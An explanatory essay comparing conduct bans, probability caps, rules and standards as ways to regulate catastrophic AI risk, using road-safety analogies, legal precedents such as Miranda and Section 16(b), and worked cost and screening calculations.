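# Conduct bans and probability caps in the regulation of catastrophic AI risk

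## What is the difference between banning an activity and capping its risk?

A *conduct ban* forbids a specified activity regardless of the risk in a particular case, so a person who does it carefully still breaks the law. A *probability cap* permits the activity only while the estimated probability of a specified harm stays below a set number.

Both approaches are under consideration for advanced artificial intelligence. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive ability (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Researchers such as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds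 for frontier AI*, ask what level of risk is acceptable, and some legislative drafts start from an amount of harm that a model must not threaten.

### One road, four laws

Traffic laws can illustrate the difference. Suppose a highway authority wants to reduce deaths on one stretch of road and is considering four laws: a 30 mph limit, a general duty to drive carefully, a closure to all traffic, and a law that allows any trip with less than a one in ten million chance of killing someone.

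| Law | What is unlawful | What someone must measure | Who measures it | When a breach comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph limit | Driving faster than 30 mph | Speed | The driver, from the speedometer; the police, with a radar gun | At once, while the car is moving |
| Duty to drive carefully | Driving with less care than a reasonable driver would take | The driving, set against the weather, the traffic and the view ahead | A police officer, then a court | Usually after a crash or a near miss |
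| Closure | Driving there at all | Whether a vehicle is on the road | Anyone, or a camera | At once, or at the barrier before the trip starts |
| Cap of one in ten million | Any trip with a chance of killing someone at or above that number | The probability of a death on that trip | The driver or an official assessor, using a statistical model | Whenever someone makes an estimate that stands up |

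The cap needs the most explanation because a probability can't be measured directly. The outcome of a trip doesn't prove whether the driver complied, since a trip well within the cap can still end in a death and one that exceeds it can end safely. The driver's own history is little help, because someone who makes two trips a day, each with exactly a one in ten million chance of killing a person, would cause a death about once in 14,000 years.

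The authority could pool everybody's trips instead. If 10,000 cars use the road each day and every trip carries exactly the permitted risk, there will be one death every 1,000 days on average. To conclude with 95% confidence that the average risk is below the cap, the authority would need about 30 million trips without a death, which would take a little over eight years on this road. (The chance of no deaths in *n* trips, each with probability *p* of a death, is roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.) Even then, the finding would cover only the average trip, while the law applies to each one. A drunk driver whose trip carries a thousand times the permitted risk would not noticeably change the total.

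So an assessor has to use a model that combines the speed, the hour, the visibility, the state of the brakes and the driver's record into a probability. Two competent assessors with different models may disagree about whether the same trip exceeds the cap. The cap is still meaningful, and unlike the other three laws, it refers directly to the harm everyone is worried about.

### Rules, standards and proxies

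Lawyers describe these differences with the terms *rule* and *standard*. A rule is a legal norm whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, describes it as a determinate legal result that follows from one or more triggering facts. His example is also a speed limit, which a driver breaks by going faster than 65 mph. The closure is a rule too, with an even simpler triggering fact. A standard, such as the duty to drive carefully, is a legal norm whose content a court or official settles when applying it to a case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of the choice, distinguishes the two by whether their content is set before or after people act, and treats a law's complexity as a separate question. A tax code can run to thousands of pages and still consist of rules.

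A probability cap has features of both a rule and a standard. Lawmakers fix the number in advance, as they would for a rule, but somebody still has to judge the risk of each trip, and that judgement can be as open to argument as whether a driver was careful.

The highway authority limits speed only because fast cars kill people. Speed is a *proxy*, a measurable feature that a law uses in place of the danger it is aimed at. A proxy doesn't match the danger exactly. A 30 mph limit is *over-inclusive*, meaning that it covers harmless cases, such as a sober driver doing 34 mph at dawn on a dry, empty road, who endangers almost nobody. It is also *under-inclusive*, because it misses harmful cases such as a tired driver doing 28 mph through fog past a school.

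The closure is over-inclusive by design. Say that a landslide has loosened the slope above the road, and the engineers cannot tell which crossing will bring the rest down. Most crossings would be harmless. The authority forbids them all, because it has no way to pick out the few that are not. This is a *prophylactic rule*: a rule that forbids more than the harmful cases because those cases are hard to pick out one by one. (A speed limit works partly in the same way, though it leaves people free to drive.)

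The *burden of proof* is the duty to establish a fact or lose the dispute. In a speeding case, the prosecution normally bears this burden and can meet it with a radar reading. Under the cap, the law could require the authority to show that a trip was too risky or the driver to show that it was safe enough, and where the evidence is thin, that choice may decide the case. A *lifting condition* is what somebody must show before a ban ends. For the closed road, it might be a survey finding the slope stable. A closure with no lifting condition lasts until the authority changes its mind.

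### The same choices for AI

The law could forbid anyone to build a specified kind of system, as the closure forbids driving. It could require developers to take "reasonable" safety measures and leave a court or regulator to decide what was reasonable. Or it could permit development as long as the estimated probability of a catastrophe stays below a stated number. Public positions in late 2026 already divide roughly along these lines. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small. This suggests that he expects the law to tolerate some residual risk, though it does not commit him to a numerical cap. Casar answered the same day that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", which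 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported alongside Amodei's proposals.

Each of these laws depends on words that are less settled than "road" or "trip".

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung take this definition from the British government and point out that the frontier moves as models improve, so an unchanged system can count as frontier AI one year and not the next.

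*Superintelligence* means an AI system that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, though definitions in legal drafts vary in ways that matter. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar also include a system that only matches people across a broad range of tasks, and one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban on building superintelligence is simple in form, but someone still has to measure whether a given system meets the definition. With the closed road, there is rarely any question about whether a vehicle is on it.

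The word *catastrophe* varies the most in meaning. A draft bill from Anthropic would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Other people use the word for the end of human control over the future, or for extinction. A probability that would be alarming for extinction might be tolerable for a billion-dollar loss, so a cap must specify both a likelihood and a severity. It must also specify a unit, because the same number would mean something different per model, per training run or per year. The cap in the road law applies per trip, and one in an AI law could use any of these units.

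### Thresholds for risk, capability and compute

Proposals for AI often contain a "threshold", which can mean three different things. A *risk threshold* limits the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. A probability cap is a risk threshold with the force of law. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, such as being able to give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen, beyond which the developer must add safeguards or stop. A *compute threshold* is based only on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually counted in floating-point operations (*FLOP*).

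On the road, training compute would correspond to engine size, capability to top speed, and risk to the chance that a particular trip kills someone. Engine size is listed in the manual, and top speed can be measured on a test track. The chance of a death is harder to measure because it depends on both of these and also on who is driving, where, and whether pedestrians have a pavement. Koessler and colleagues similarly describe compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, with each step towards risk giving a quantity that is more relevant but harder to measure. They say risk depends not only on the model's abilities but also on how many malicious people want to use it, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared.

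*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that a compute threshold is an imperfect proxy because it can miss smaller models with dangerous abilities and swamp evaluators with large models that have only benign abilities. The first problem gets worse as training methods improve, because developers can reach a given level of ability with less compute. For this reason, both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an initial filter for picking out models that need closer scrutiny.

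The same compute threshold can carry different legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and requires their providers to evaluate the models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill also starts at 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, but crossing that threshold would trigger a pause on development until a new federal department has its staff and safety rules in place.

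The labels can mislead. OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues classify as capability thresholds, because the policy defined them by what a model could do and gave no likelihood of harm. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. The limits could rise as safeguards improve. They are also capability thresholds, and applying them doesn't require estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

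The types can also work together. A highway authority might choose a 30 mph limit because its engineers estimate that, at that speed, the chance of a death stays under one in ten million. Drivers then need to know only the speed limit, not the probability behind it. For AI at present, Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to proceed.

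### Known odds and unknown odds

All of this assumes that the engineers have a meaningful estimate to put in the file. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people conflate in ordinary speech. He used "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics of past experience, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they don't know the distribution, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no group of similar instances to count.

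The danger of an accident on a road with decades of accident records is a risk in Knight's sense, because those records can be used to estimate its probability. The danger from the first motor car on a road built for horses was closer to uncertainty. An engineer of the time could have estimated the car's chance of killing someone, but had no data from earlier cars to check the estimate against.

Knight thought that people in this position still use numbers. They express their opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then act on it as they would on any other probability. He did not treat the boundary as absolute, because even uncertain judgements show some regularity in large enough groups. Known odds are so useful because cases can be grouped. An insurer with 100,000 drivers can predict its yearly claims fairly well even though it cannot predict any single crash. Knight thought that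 a sensible person hardly ever treats one gamble in complete isolation. The one exception he allowed was a decision that stakes the person's whole fortune or life.

Regulators use "risk" more loosely than Knight did, for any combination of likelihood and severity. In their sense, an *unquantifiable risk* is one for which the evidence supports no probability estimate, or only a very wide range of them. This is a matter of degree, since the range can be wider or narrower. If the evidence for a trip supports a range from one in a billion to one in a hundred million, the driver is under the cap at every point in that range. But if the range extends up to one in a thousand, nobody can tell from the cap whether the trip is lawful.

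Aviation regulators can cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, they have empirical data and understand well how aircraft fail. The Forum says that frontier AI lacks historical data, could fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are difficult to model. Frontier AI also provides few comparable events from which to estimate a probability. Koessler and colleagues expect much of the danger to come from a few decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and each new frontier model differs from earlier ones.

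## When is a fixed rule better than judging each case?

A highway authority that sets a 30 mph limit has to work out a sensible speed before anyone drives. If it imposes a duty to drive carefully instead, drivers, police officers and courts have to work that out trip by trip. Kaplow's economic analysis starts from this difference. A rule, such as the speed limit, usually costs more to write, while a standard, such as the duty to drive carefully, usually costs more each time somebody has to apply it or predict how a court will. Which one is cheaper overall therefore depends on how often people use the law.

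### How many uses pay for a rule

As a made-up example, suppose a rule takes 100 hours of lawyers' time to write and 1 hour per use, while a standard takes 10 hours to write and 10 hours per use.

| Number of uses | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 20 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,010 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,010 |

A fixed rule and case-by-case judgment cost the same at 10 uses. This break-even point is the extra cost of writing the rule (90) divided by what the rule saves per use (9).

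A "use" is any occasion on which someone needs to know what the law requires, and most uses never reach a court. A road with 10,000 cars a day passes the break-even point in under two minutes. By contrast, nobody drafts a rule on how far to stay behind a lorry carrying an elephant, because this happens so rarely that drafting the rule would cost more than it could save.

Whether a law is a rule or a standard also affects what people do. Suppose a haulage firm wants to know how fast its lorries may go. Under the standard, a legal opinion costs 10 but would save the firm only 6 in expected penalties, so the firm guesses. Under the rule, finding out costs 1, so the firm checks and complies. Kaplow concluded that people's conduct is more likely to reflect what the law requires when they can work out more cheaply how a rule applies to them. This is an advantage only if the lawmakers chose well,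 because more drivers will also follow a limit that the engineers got wrong.

### How precise should a law be?

Before Kaplow's work, *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) treated the choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case judgment as a matter of degree. A law can be as vague as "drive reasonably" or as precise as a schedule of exact speeds. More precise laws make it clearer what people may do and make disputes cheaper to settle. They also cost more to negotiate and draft, and their wording fails to fit their purpose in more cases. The best level of precision is the one at which a little more would cost as much as it saved.

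The example can also include the cost of a poor fit. Suppose the speed limit slows some drivers who endanger nobody and misses others who are dangerous, at an average cost of 3 per use. The rule then costs 4 per use instead of 1, and the break-even point rises from 10 uses to 15. If the poor fit costs 9 per use, the rule costs as much per use as judging each case, and the drafting cost is never recovered.

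Kaplow thought that lawyers are too quick to blame rules for being crude, because they tend to compare a simple rule with a complicated standard. A highway authority could set different speed limits for fog, darkness and heavy vehicles, and a court could reduce "careful driving" to a crude test. A limit on training compute is crude because it depends on only one variable. Lawmakers could write a more expensive rule that also depended on a model's scores on specified tests and the security of the building where it runs, and it would still be a rule.

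### Why follow a rule when it misses its purpose?

A rule has to bind in some cases where it doesn't serve its purpose, or it isn't working as a rule. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained why in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), using the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they tend to annoy customers. The ban covers a quiet, well-trained dog but not a customer who sings. If the waiters let in every dog that seemed quiet, the rule about dogs would become a policy against annoyance, which each waiter would apply as he saw fit. For the same reason, a driver stopped for speeding on an empty road has no defence in saying that nobody was in danger, even if that is true.

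Schauer accepted that this produces some wrong results. He thought the price could be worth paying where the people who would otherwise judge each case are likely to misjudge it, or where lawmakers don't want those people to have the power to decide. (He also allowed that a strong enough reason could override a rule in an extreme case.)

This argument has some force for AI. A company deciding whether its own training run is safe has already spent money on it and stands to lose more if the answer is no. The company also knows more about the run than any outsider who might check. A rule that forbids runs of a certain kind takes the decision away from the company, even when the company would have been right. If nearly all such runs are harmless, that is a lot to give up to stop a few dangerous ones, although prophylactic rules are designed to make this trade.

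### Where a probability cap falls

A probability cap sets a fixed limit in advance, as a rule does, but the people applying it must judge each case, as they would under a standard. A cap could therefore take a lot of work both to write and to apply. The text may be only one line long, but lawmakers would have to agree in public on an acceptable chance of mass death, which could take as much work as writing a detailed rule. If the cap takes 100 units of work to write and 10 per use, and a standard takes 10 to write and 10 per use, the cap takes 90 more units however often it is used.

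That comparison is a little unfair to the cap, though. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court has to decide both how likely the harm was and how much risk is tolerable. A cap settles the tolerable level once, for everybody. If this lowers the cost of each use from 10 to 8, the cap becomes cheaper than the standard after 45 uses. A cap also makes it harder for a regulator to quietly tolerate more risk from one company than from another.

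A developer subject to a probability cap may not know in advance whether it is complying. Suppose the cap is one in 10,000 per training run. The developer's own assessors put the risk at one in 50,000, and the regulator's assessors put it at one in 2,000. The developer won't know whether the run is lawful until someone with authority chooses between the two estimates. A driver under a legal duty to be careful has much the same problem, because someone else may later decide what counted as careful.

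An agency could avoid this problem by making the estimate once for a whole class of systems and publishing conditions for developers to meet. Developers would then be following a rule, and the cap would constrain the agency.

A conduct ban has the opposite pattern of costs. If a rule closing the road costs 10 to write and 1 each time it is applied, it is cheaper than the speed limit, the duty of care and the cap, however much traffic there is. The main loss is the value of the journeys people can no longer make, which these figures leave out and which could be very large for AI. The figures also assume that anyone can recognise the forbidden activity. A ban defined by its outcome, such as a ban on building superintelligence, may need a new judgement about each system, which would remove much of its advantage.

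### When the harm may happen only once

Standards become clearer as courts decide cases. Judges have heard so many cases about road accidents that a lawyer can usually say what "careful driving" requires at a junction or in heavy rain, even though the phrase sounds vague. Each precedent turns part of the standard into something like a rule, which makes it easier for later users to find out what the law means. This process requires many accidents, none so severe that the courts can no longer function.

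An AI catastrophe may not meet either condition. Until one happens, no court can determine from an actual case what care would have prevented it. If one does happen, there may be no court left to hear a second case.

Even if the courts survive, the company may be unable to pay. A company worth $500 billion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay at most 5% of it. A 1% chance of that damage is an expected loss of $100 billion to the public, but only $5 billion to the company. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the company's expected legal bill is zero. Its managers would still want to survive, but the threat of a lawsuit would give them no further reason to prevent the catastrophe.

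Lawmakers can use a standard without waiting for harm to occur. Prosecutors charge dangerous drivers who have not hit anyone, and they could treat a careless AI developer the same way after a near miss. A regulator can also apply a standard before the developer acts. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) is a chapter on how specific the regulation of frontier AI should be. Schuett and colleagues distinguish measures that punish past conduct, such as fines and tort liability, from measures that come beforehand, such as requiring developers to obtain a licence or submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They don't say which measures are best, but they expect that regulators will need several.

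Drafting a rule is more worthwhile the more often the law is used. Catastrophes are rare, but a developer uses the law whenever it considers starting a training run, releasing a model, relaxing a safeguard or letting a model act without supervision. If five companies each make 40 such decisions a year, the law is used 200 times, and the rule costs 300 while the standard costs 2,010. But if most of the danger comes from a few large decisions, as Koessler and colleagues expect, each company may make only two a year. The law is then used 10 times, and the rule and the standard cost the same in the first year, so frequency alone doesn't settle which is better.

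The size of the harm can also outweigh the other costs. Suppose a catastrophe costs 1,000,000 in the same units, and one form of law raises its probability by one in 10,000 per decision. That form adds 100 to the expected cost of each decision, far more than the 9 that a rule saves. The choice should then depend on which form leads to fewer fatal mistakes. A standard can fail if developers interpret it in their own favour or persuade the regulator to side with them. Rules can miss dangers that their drafters didn't list. For example, a model could pass every required test for help with pathogens and cyberattacks but be dangerous in some other way.

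### Can rules keep up?

Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules for AI can quickly become outdated and can encourage box-ticking, in which a company completes the required steps without thinking much about the danger. They point out that a regulator often can't anticipate how the technology will change, so it may have to revise the scope of regulation over time.

Suppose each new version of the rule costs lawmakers 100, while the standard stays in force without amendment. Each use of the rule saves 9 compared with the standard, so over the long run the rule is cheaper only if people use each version more than about 11 times (100 ÷ 9). With 10 large decisions a year and a rule that lasts one year, the standard is slightly cheaper.

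Defenders of rules reply that the legislature can set the basic duty in a statute and let an agency revise the details. The European Union's AI Act works this way for its compute threshold, which the European Commission can change without new legislation. If revising a rule costs an agency 20 instead of 100, three uses of each version are enough to recover the cost.

This reply is sound on cost, but it works only if the agency understands the systems, can get information from the companies that build them, and resists requests for exceptions. If the agency amends the rule whenever a developer makes a convincing case that its own model is harmless, it is back to judging each case and loses the protection against error that Schauer described. It can also respond only to changes it has noticed. A speed limit that is wrong for six months may cause a few deaths, whereas a six-month gap in an AI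 rule could be long enough for something irreversible to happen.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues use the word "principle" for roughly what Kaplow calls a standard, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Developers would interpret the principle, and a regulator would then check whether their conduct was consistent with it. A corresponding rule would require developers to evaluate a system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Schuett and colleagues treat principles and rules as the ends of a spectrum, and different requirements can fall at different points on it. A legislature could also write a broad requirement into a statute and leave the details to regulations or voluntary standards.

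For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers start mainly with high-level principles, although they think some requirements could already be rules. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their regulators' capacity. They expect that the approach should become more rule-based over time.

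They state the assumptions behind this advice, which are mostly about who knows what. They assume that people understand the risks poorly, that the risks are changing fast, and that many safety practices are still at an early stage. They think developers are best placed to invent better practices and can cope with some legal uncertainty, but have incentives that don't match the public interest. Regulators, in their view, have limited expertise and information, and are better at assessing whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions are wrong, they say, a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable.

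The main obstacle to writing a fixed rule is not knowing what safe behaviour looks like. American biosafety guidelines can specify containment measures for each class of laboratory, down to where to put the handwashing sinks, because people have long experience of handling pathogens. Nobody can yet write the equivalent for frontier AI with the same confidence. However, more experience doesn't always lead to more rules. Schuett and colleagues also mention American nuclear regulation, which relied on detailed rules and became more principle-based over time, the reverse of the path they propose for AI.

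Their assumptions are also in tension. Under a principle, the first judgement about what safety requires is made by the developer, whose incentives are part of the problem. Close oversight is supposed to correct for this. But if regulators start with limited expertise, oversight will be weakest in the early years, when the law would rely on principles the most. This is presumably why Schuett and colleagues call the need for regulatory capacity urgent.

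Whether that is good enough depends on how dangerous those early years are. With most technologies, regulators learn from early mistakes which rules to write, and society can absorb the damage in the meantime. A catastrophic mistake might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Someone who takes this possibility seriously could accept nearly all of the chapter's assumptions and still reverse the order, starting with a simple rule against the most dangerous step and relaxing it as knowledge improves.

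A ban also avoids the central difficulty with detailed rules, because lawmakers don't need to know how to do something safely to forbid it. They need to describe the activity and accept the loss of its benefits while the ban lasts. Schuett and colleagues want regulation that both reduces risk and promotes innovation, so they would count that loss heavily. Weighing it against the chance of an irreversible mistake requires a judgement about stakes, which can't be settled by the number of uses or the cost of drafting.

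## When may the law forbid conduct that is usually harmless?

A highway authority that closes a road beneath a loose slope stops many drivers who would have passed safely. Lawmakers and judges have likewise accepted rules that block some harmless conduct to prevent harm in more ordinary settings, including police interviews, price agreements, share dealing and drink-driving. Their reasons apply only partly to AI.

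### Confessions without a warning

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling people to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. American courts once tested confessions mainly by asking whether each was voluntary. A judge had to work out what had happened in a closed room, often from the conflicting accounts of the suspect and the police.

In *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), the Supreme Court added a fixed rule. Before questioning a suspect in custody, the police must tell him that he may stay silent, that prosecutors can use what he says, and that he may have a lawyer, or a free one if he can't afford to pay. Without these warnings, prosecutors generally can't use his answers to prove his guilt, even if he spoke willingly. Caminker (2001) notes that scholars have long seen such rules as "overprotecting" constitutional rights, because they give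 people more protection than the rights seem to require.

Klein (2001), in *Identifying and (Re)formulating Prophylactic Rules, Safe Harbors, and Incidental Rights*, describes the resulting puzzle. If every unwarned statement counts as compelled, courts should not allow the exceptions they do, such as using the statement to challenge a defendant who tells a different story at trial. But if some unwarned statements are not compelled, it is unclear what authority the Supreme Court has to overturn a state conviction because the police forgot the warning.

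Strauss (1988) had already argued in *The Ubiquity of Prophylactic Rules* that *Miranda* is not exceptional. Judges regularly protect a constitutional right with a rule that is wider than the right, because they know that they and other officials will make mistakes if they decide every case on its facts. For example, American judges are suspicious of most laws that single out speech for its content, although some would do no harm, because a government that wants to silence its critics can usually think of a respectable reason.

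*Miranda* and free-speech law make over-inclusive rules look normal, but they are limited precedents for banning an industry because they restrain police and governments. A ban on developing AI would restrain private companies, which don't usually have to justify their activities to a court before they begin. Antitrust and securities law are closer comparisons.

### Price-fixing and share dealing

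The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade a little, so courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. This can take years of argument between economists. Courts skip this inquiry when competitors agree to fix prices. Such an agreement is illegal *per se*, meaning in itself, and the companies can't defend it by proving that their prices were fair.

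Per se rules give only partial support to a ban on conduct that is usually harmless. Courts adopt these rules after long experience shows them that a practice is nearly always harmful, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence. Even with that experience, courts sometimes change their minds. In 1911 the Supreme Court made agreements between manufacturers and shops on minimum resale prices illegal per se, and in 2007 it moved them to the rule of reason.

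The American rule on *short-swing profits* is a better match, because it also covers many innocent trades. Section 16(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to a company's directors, its officers and anyone who owns more than 10% of a class of its shares. If they buy and sell the company's shares within six months, in either order, the company can recover the profit, even if they didn't use inside information. The U.S. Supreme Court majority explained in *Reliance Electric Co. v. Emerson Electric Co.* (1972) that Congress had thought a "flat rule" was the only effective way to curb insider trading. Misuse of inside information is hard to prove, but anyone can check dates and shareholdings.

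The case also shows how people get around a flat rule. Emerson had bought 13.2% of another company, Dodge, in a failed takeover. On its lawyer's advice, it sold enough shares to reduce its holding to 9.96%, then sold the rest two weeks later, still within six months of the purchase. The court let Emerson keep the profit on the second sale because by then it no longer owned more than 10%. The majority thought Congress should amend the rule if it wanted to stop this, rather than have judges search for each investor's intent. Three dissenters thought the decision defeated the purpose of the Act. An AI developer might similarly split a large training run into two runs below a compute threshold, so lawmakers would need to say in advance when separate runs count as one.

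The short-swing rule is fairly mild, since an insider who breaks it only has to give up the profit. As the American Bar Association's *Repeal or Amend Section 16(b)* explains, the Securities and Exchange Commission can't bring the case, so the company must sue, or a shareholder must sue on its behalf.

### Proving danger or presuming it

Criminal law raises a harder problem, because a conviction is a public statement that somebody did wrong. German lawyers distinguish *concrete endangerment*, where the prosecution must prove that somebody was in danger, from *abstract endangerment*, where committing the described act is enough. Drunk driving can be either. A driver who is too drunk to drive safely faces up to one year in prison under the German Criminal Code, whether or not anyone else was on the road. If he also endangers another person or valuable property, the maximum is five years.

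Duff and Marshall (2015) think, in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, that the term "abstract endangerment" covers two importantly different kinds of conduct. Suppose someone drives round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road and, by luck, nothing is coming. He endangers nobody, but he takes a risk, because he doesn't know that the road is clear. Suppose another driver is slightly over the legal alcohol limit and has taken tests showing that this much alcohol doesn't affect her driving. She neither endangers anyone nor takes an unreasonable risk, but she breaks the law too.

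The law could exempt drivers who know that they are safe, but the exemption would also appeal to drivers who wrongly believe they are. Duff and Marshall consider letting people earn an exemption by passing a special test. Somebody would have to pay for the tests, and if drivers did, richer people could buy their way out of rules that bind everyone else. The rules would also still bind a safe driver who had not taken the test. Similarly, a licensing system for AI developers would forbid unlicensed work even by a careful company.

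Duff and Marshall conclude that there are two reasons for making conduct a crime. One is that the conduct itself is wrong because it causes or risks harm. The other is that the conduct breaks a regulation that prevents harm overall. Citizens have a duty to obey such a regulation, so breaking it is wrong even when the particular breach is safe. Only the second reason applies to the driver who passed her tests.

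### Who may impose a risk on others?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) held that people have rights that neither the state nor anyone else may violate, which makes it hard to justify forbidding an act that may harm nobody. He considered whether the law should forbid a risky act, allow it if the person compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk.

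Nozick saw several problems with relying on compensation. He imagined a man who announces that he may break your arm in the next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You would spend the month in fear, even if the money fully made up for the injury. If the law allowed such attacks, many people who were never attacked would still live in fear, and nobody would compensate them. Some injuries may also be beyond compensation, and the person who causes them may not have enough money to pay. These last two problems would limit compensation after an AI catastrophe, just as they would limit lawsuits.

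Nozick then asked how likely a harm must be before imposing the risk violates someone's rights. One option is to multiply the probability of the harm by its severity and forbid anything above a fixed threshold. But people who believe in natural rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them. A threshold that low would require the law to forbid a great many everyday activities. Nozick found no principled way to set the threshold.

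This is a problem for probability caps as well as for bans, because one in 10,000 isn't an obvious place to set the limit. Nozick suggested that a society might allow mining and trains but forbid a game of Russian roulette that puts others at no greater risk, because the game isn't valuable enough. On this view, the value of the activity matters as well as the probability of harm.

Nozick also asked who should pay for a ban. An epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone, and a driving ban would burden him only because other people can't tell which epileptics are safe. Perhaps the people who gain safety should pay for his taxis. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he applied this idea to private law enforcement, which he thought a dominant protection agency could forbid as too risky if it paid compensation.

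Nozick didn't think that neighbours owe a factory owner compensation when they stop him from using a dangerous process. A company that may not build superintelligence seems more like the factory owner than the epileptic who is forbidden to drive, because it loses a chance of profit rather than an ordinary part of daily life. It is harder to say what society would owe to patients who miss out on a cure that the system might have found.

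### When does a ban beat screening?

A ban is most attractive when dangerous cases are hard to tell from safe ones, people would otherwise decide for themselves whether their own conduct is safe, missing a danger does far more harm than stopping something safe, and the forbidden conduct has little value. The examples meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Rule | Why dangerous cases are hard to identify | Who would otherwise judge first | Cost of missing one | What the rule gives up |
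|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Miranda* warnings | Questioning happens in private | The police | A forced confession, perhaps a wrongful conviction | Some voluntary confessions |
| Per se ban on price-fixing | Effects on a market are hard to measure | The companies | Higher prices for customers | A few harmless agreements |
| Short-swing rule | Use of inside information is hard to prove | The insider | Losses for other investors | Quick trades by insiders |
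| Alcohol limit | Alcohol affects drivers differently | The driver | A death | Driving home after a few drinks |

A simple formula puts the conditions together. The alternative to a ban is *screening*, which means examining each case and stopping the ones that look dangerous. Suppose that:

- a share *q* of cases are dangerous, and each one that goes ahead causes a loss *L*;
- each safe case that goes ahead is worth *B*;
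- screening misses a share *m* of the dangerous cases and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the safe ones.

A ban costs (1−q)·B per case on average, because it gives up the value of all the safe ones. Screening costs q·m·L for the dangerous cases it misses, plus f·(1−q)·B for the safe cases it blocks. The ban is better when

**q·m·L > (1−f)·(1−q)·B**

If q is 1%, m is 20% and f is 10%, then 100 of every 10,000 cases are dangerous, and screening lets 20 of them through. It also lets through 8,910 of the 9,900 safe cases. Replacing screening with a ban would prevent 20 losses but give up 8,910 benefits, which is worthwhile only if L is more than about 446 times B.

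| Change to the example | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 446 × B |
| Screening misses 2% of dangerous cases instead of 20% | 4,455 × B |
| Screening misses 50% of dangerous cases | 178 × B |
| Screening blocks 50% of safe cases instead of 10% | 248 × B |
| One case in 1,000 is dangerous instead of one in 100 | 4,496 × B |

If the harm is small enough, even screening isn't worth it. In the original example, screening catches 80 dangerous cases and blocks 990 safe ones, so leaving people alone is best unless L is more than about 12 times B. Screening is best when L is between about 12 and 446 times B, and a ban is best above that.

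The formula assumes that screening is free and that all dangerous cases are equally bad and bring no benefits. It counts a single loss of 1,000 as no worse than a thousand losses of 1, which is doubtful if the single loss is human extinction. It also assumes that *q* is known. A choice without known probabilities needs a different argument.

The calculation also assumes that everyone obeys the ban. If 5 of the 100 dangerous cases go ahead illegally, the ban prevents only 15 more losses than screening, and L must exceed 594 times B. If 20 go ahead, the ban prevents no more harm than screening and still gives up all the benefits. A ban that careful companies obey and reckless ones ignore could easily be worse than screening.

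### Punishing people who endangered nobody

In the original example, 99 out of every 100 cases that the ban covers are safe. Many people would object to a criminal law that forbids so much safe conduct. Duff and Marshall mention a stricter condition from the legal philosopher Douglas Husak, under which such an offence is justified only if more than half of those who commit it cause harm or create an unjustified risk. Duff and Marshall wouldn't necessarily insist on a majority. They think the required proportion depends on how serious the possible harm is and how much the law restricts people's liberty.

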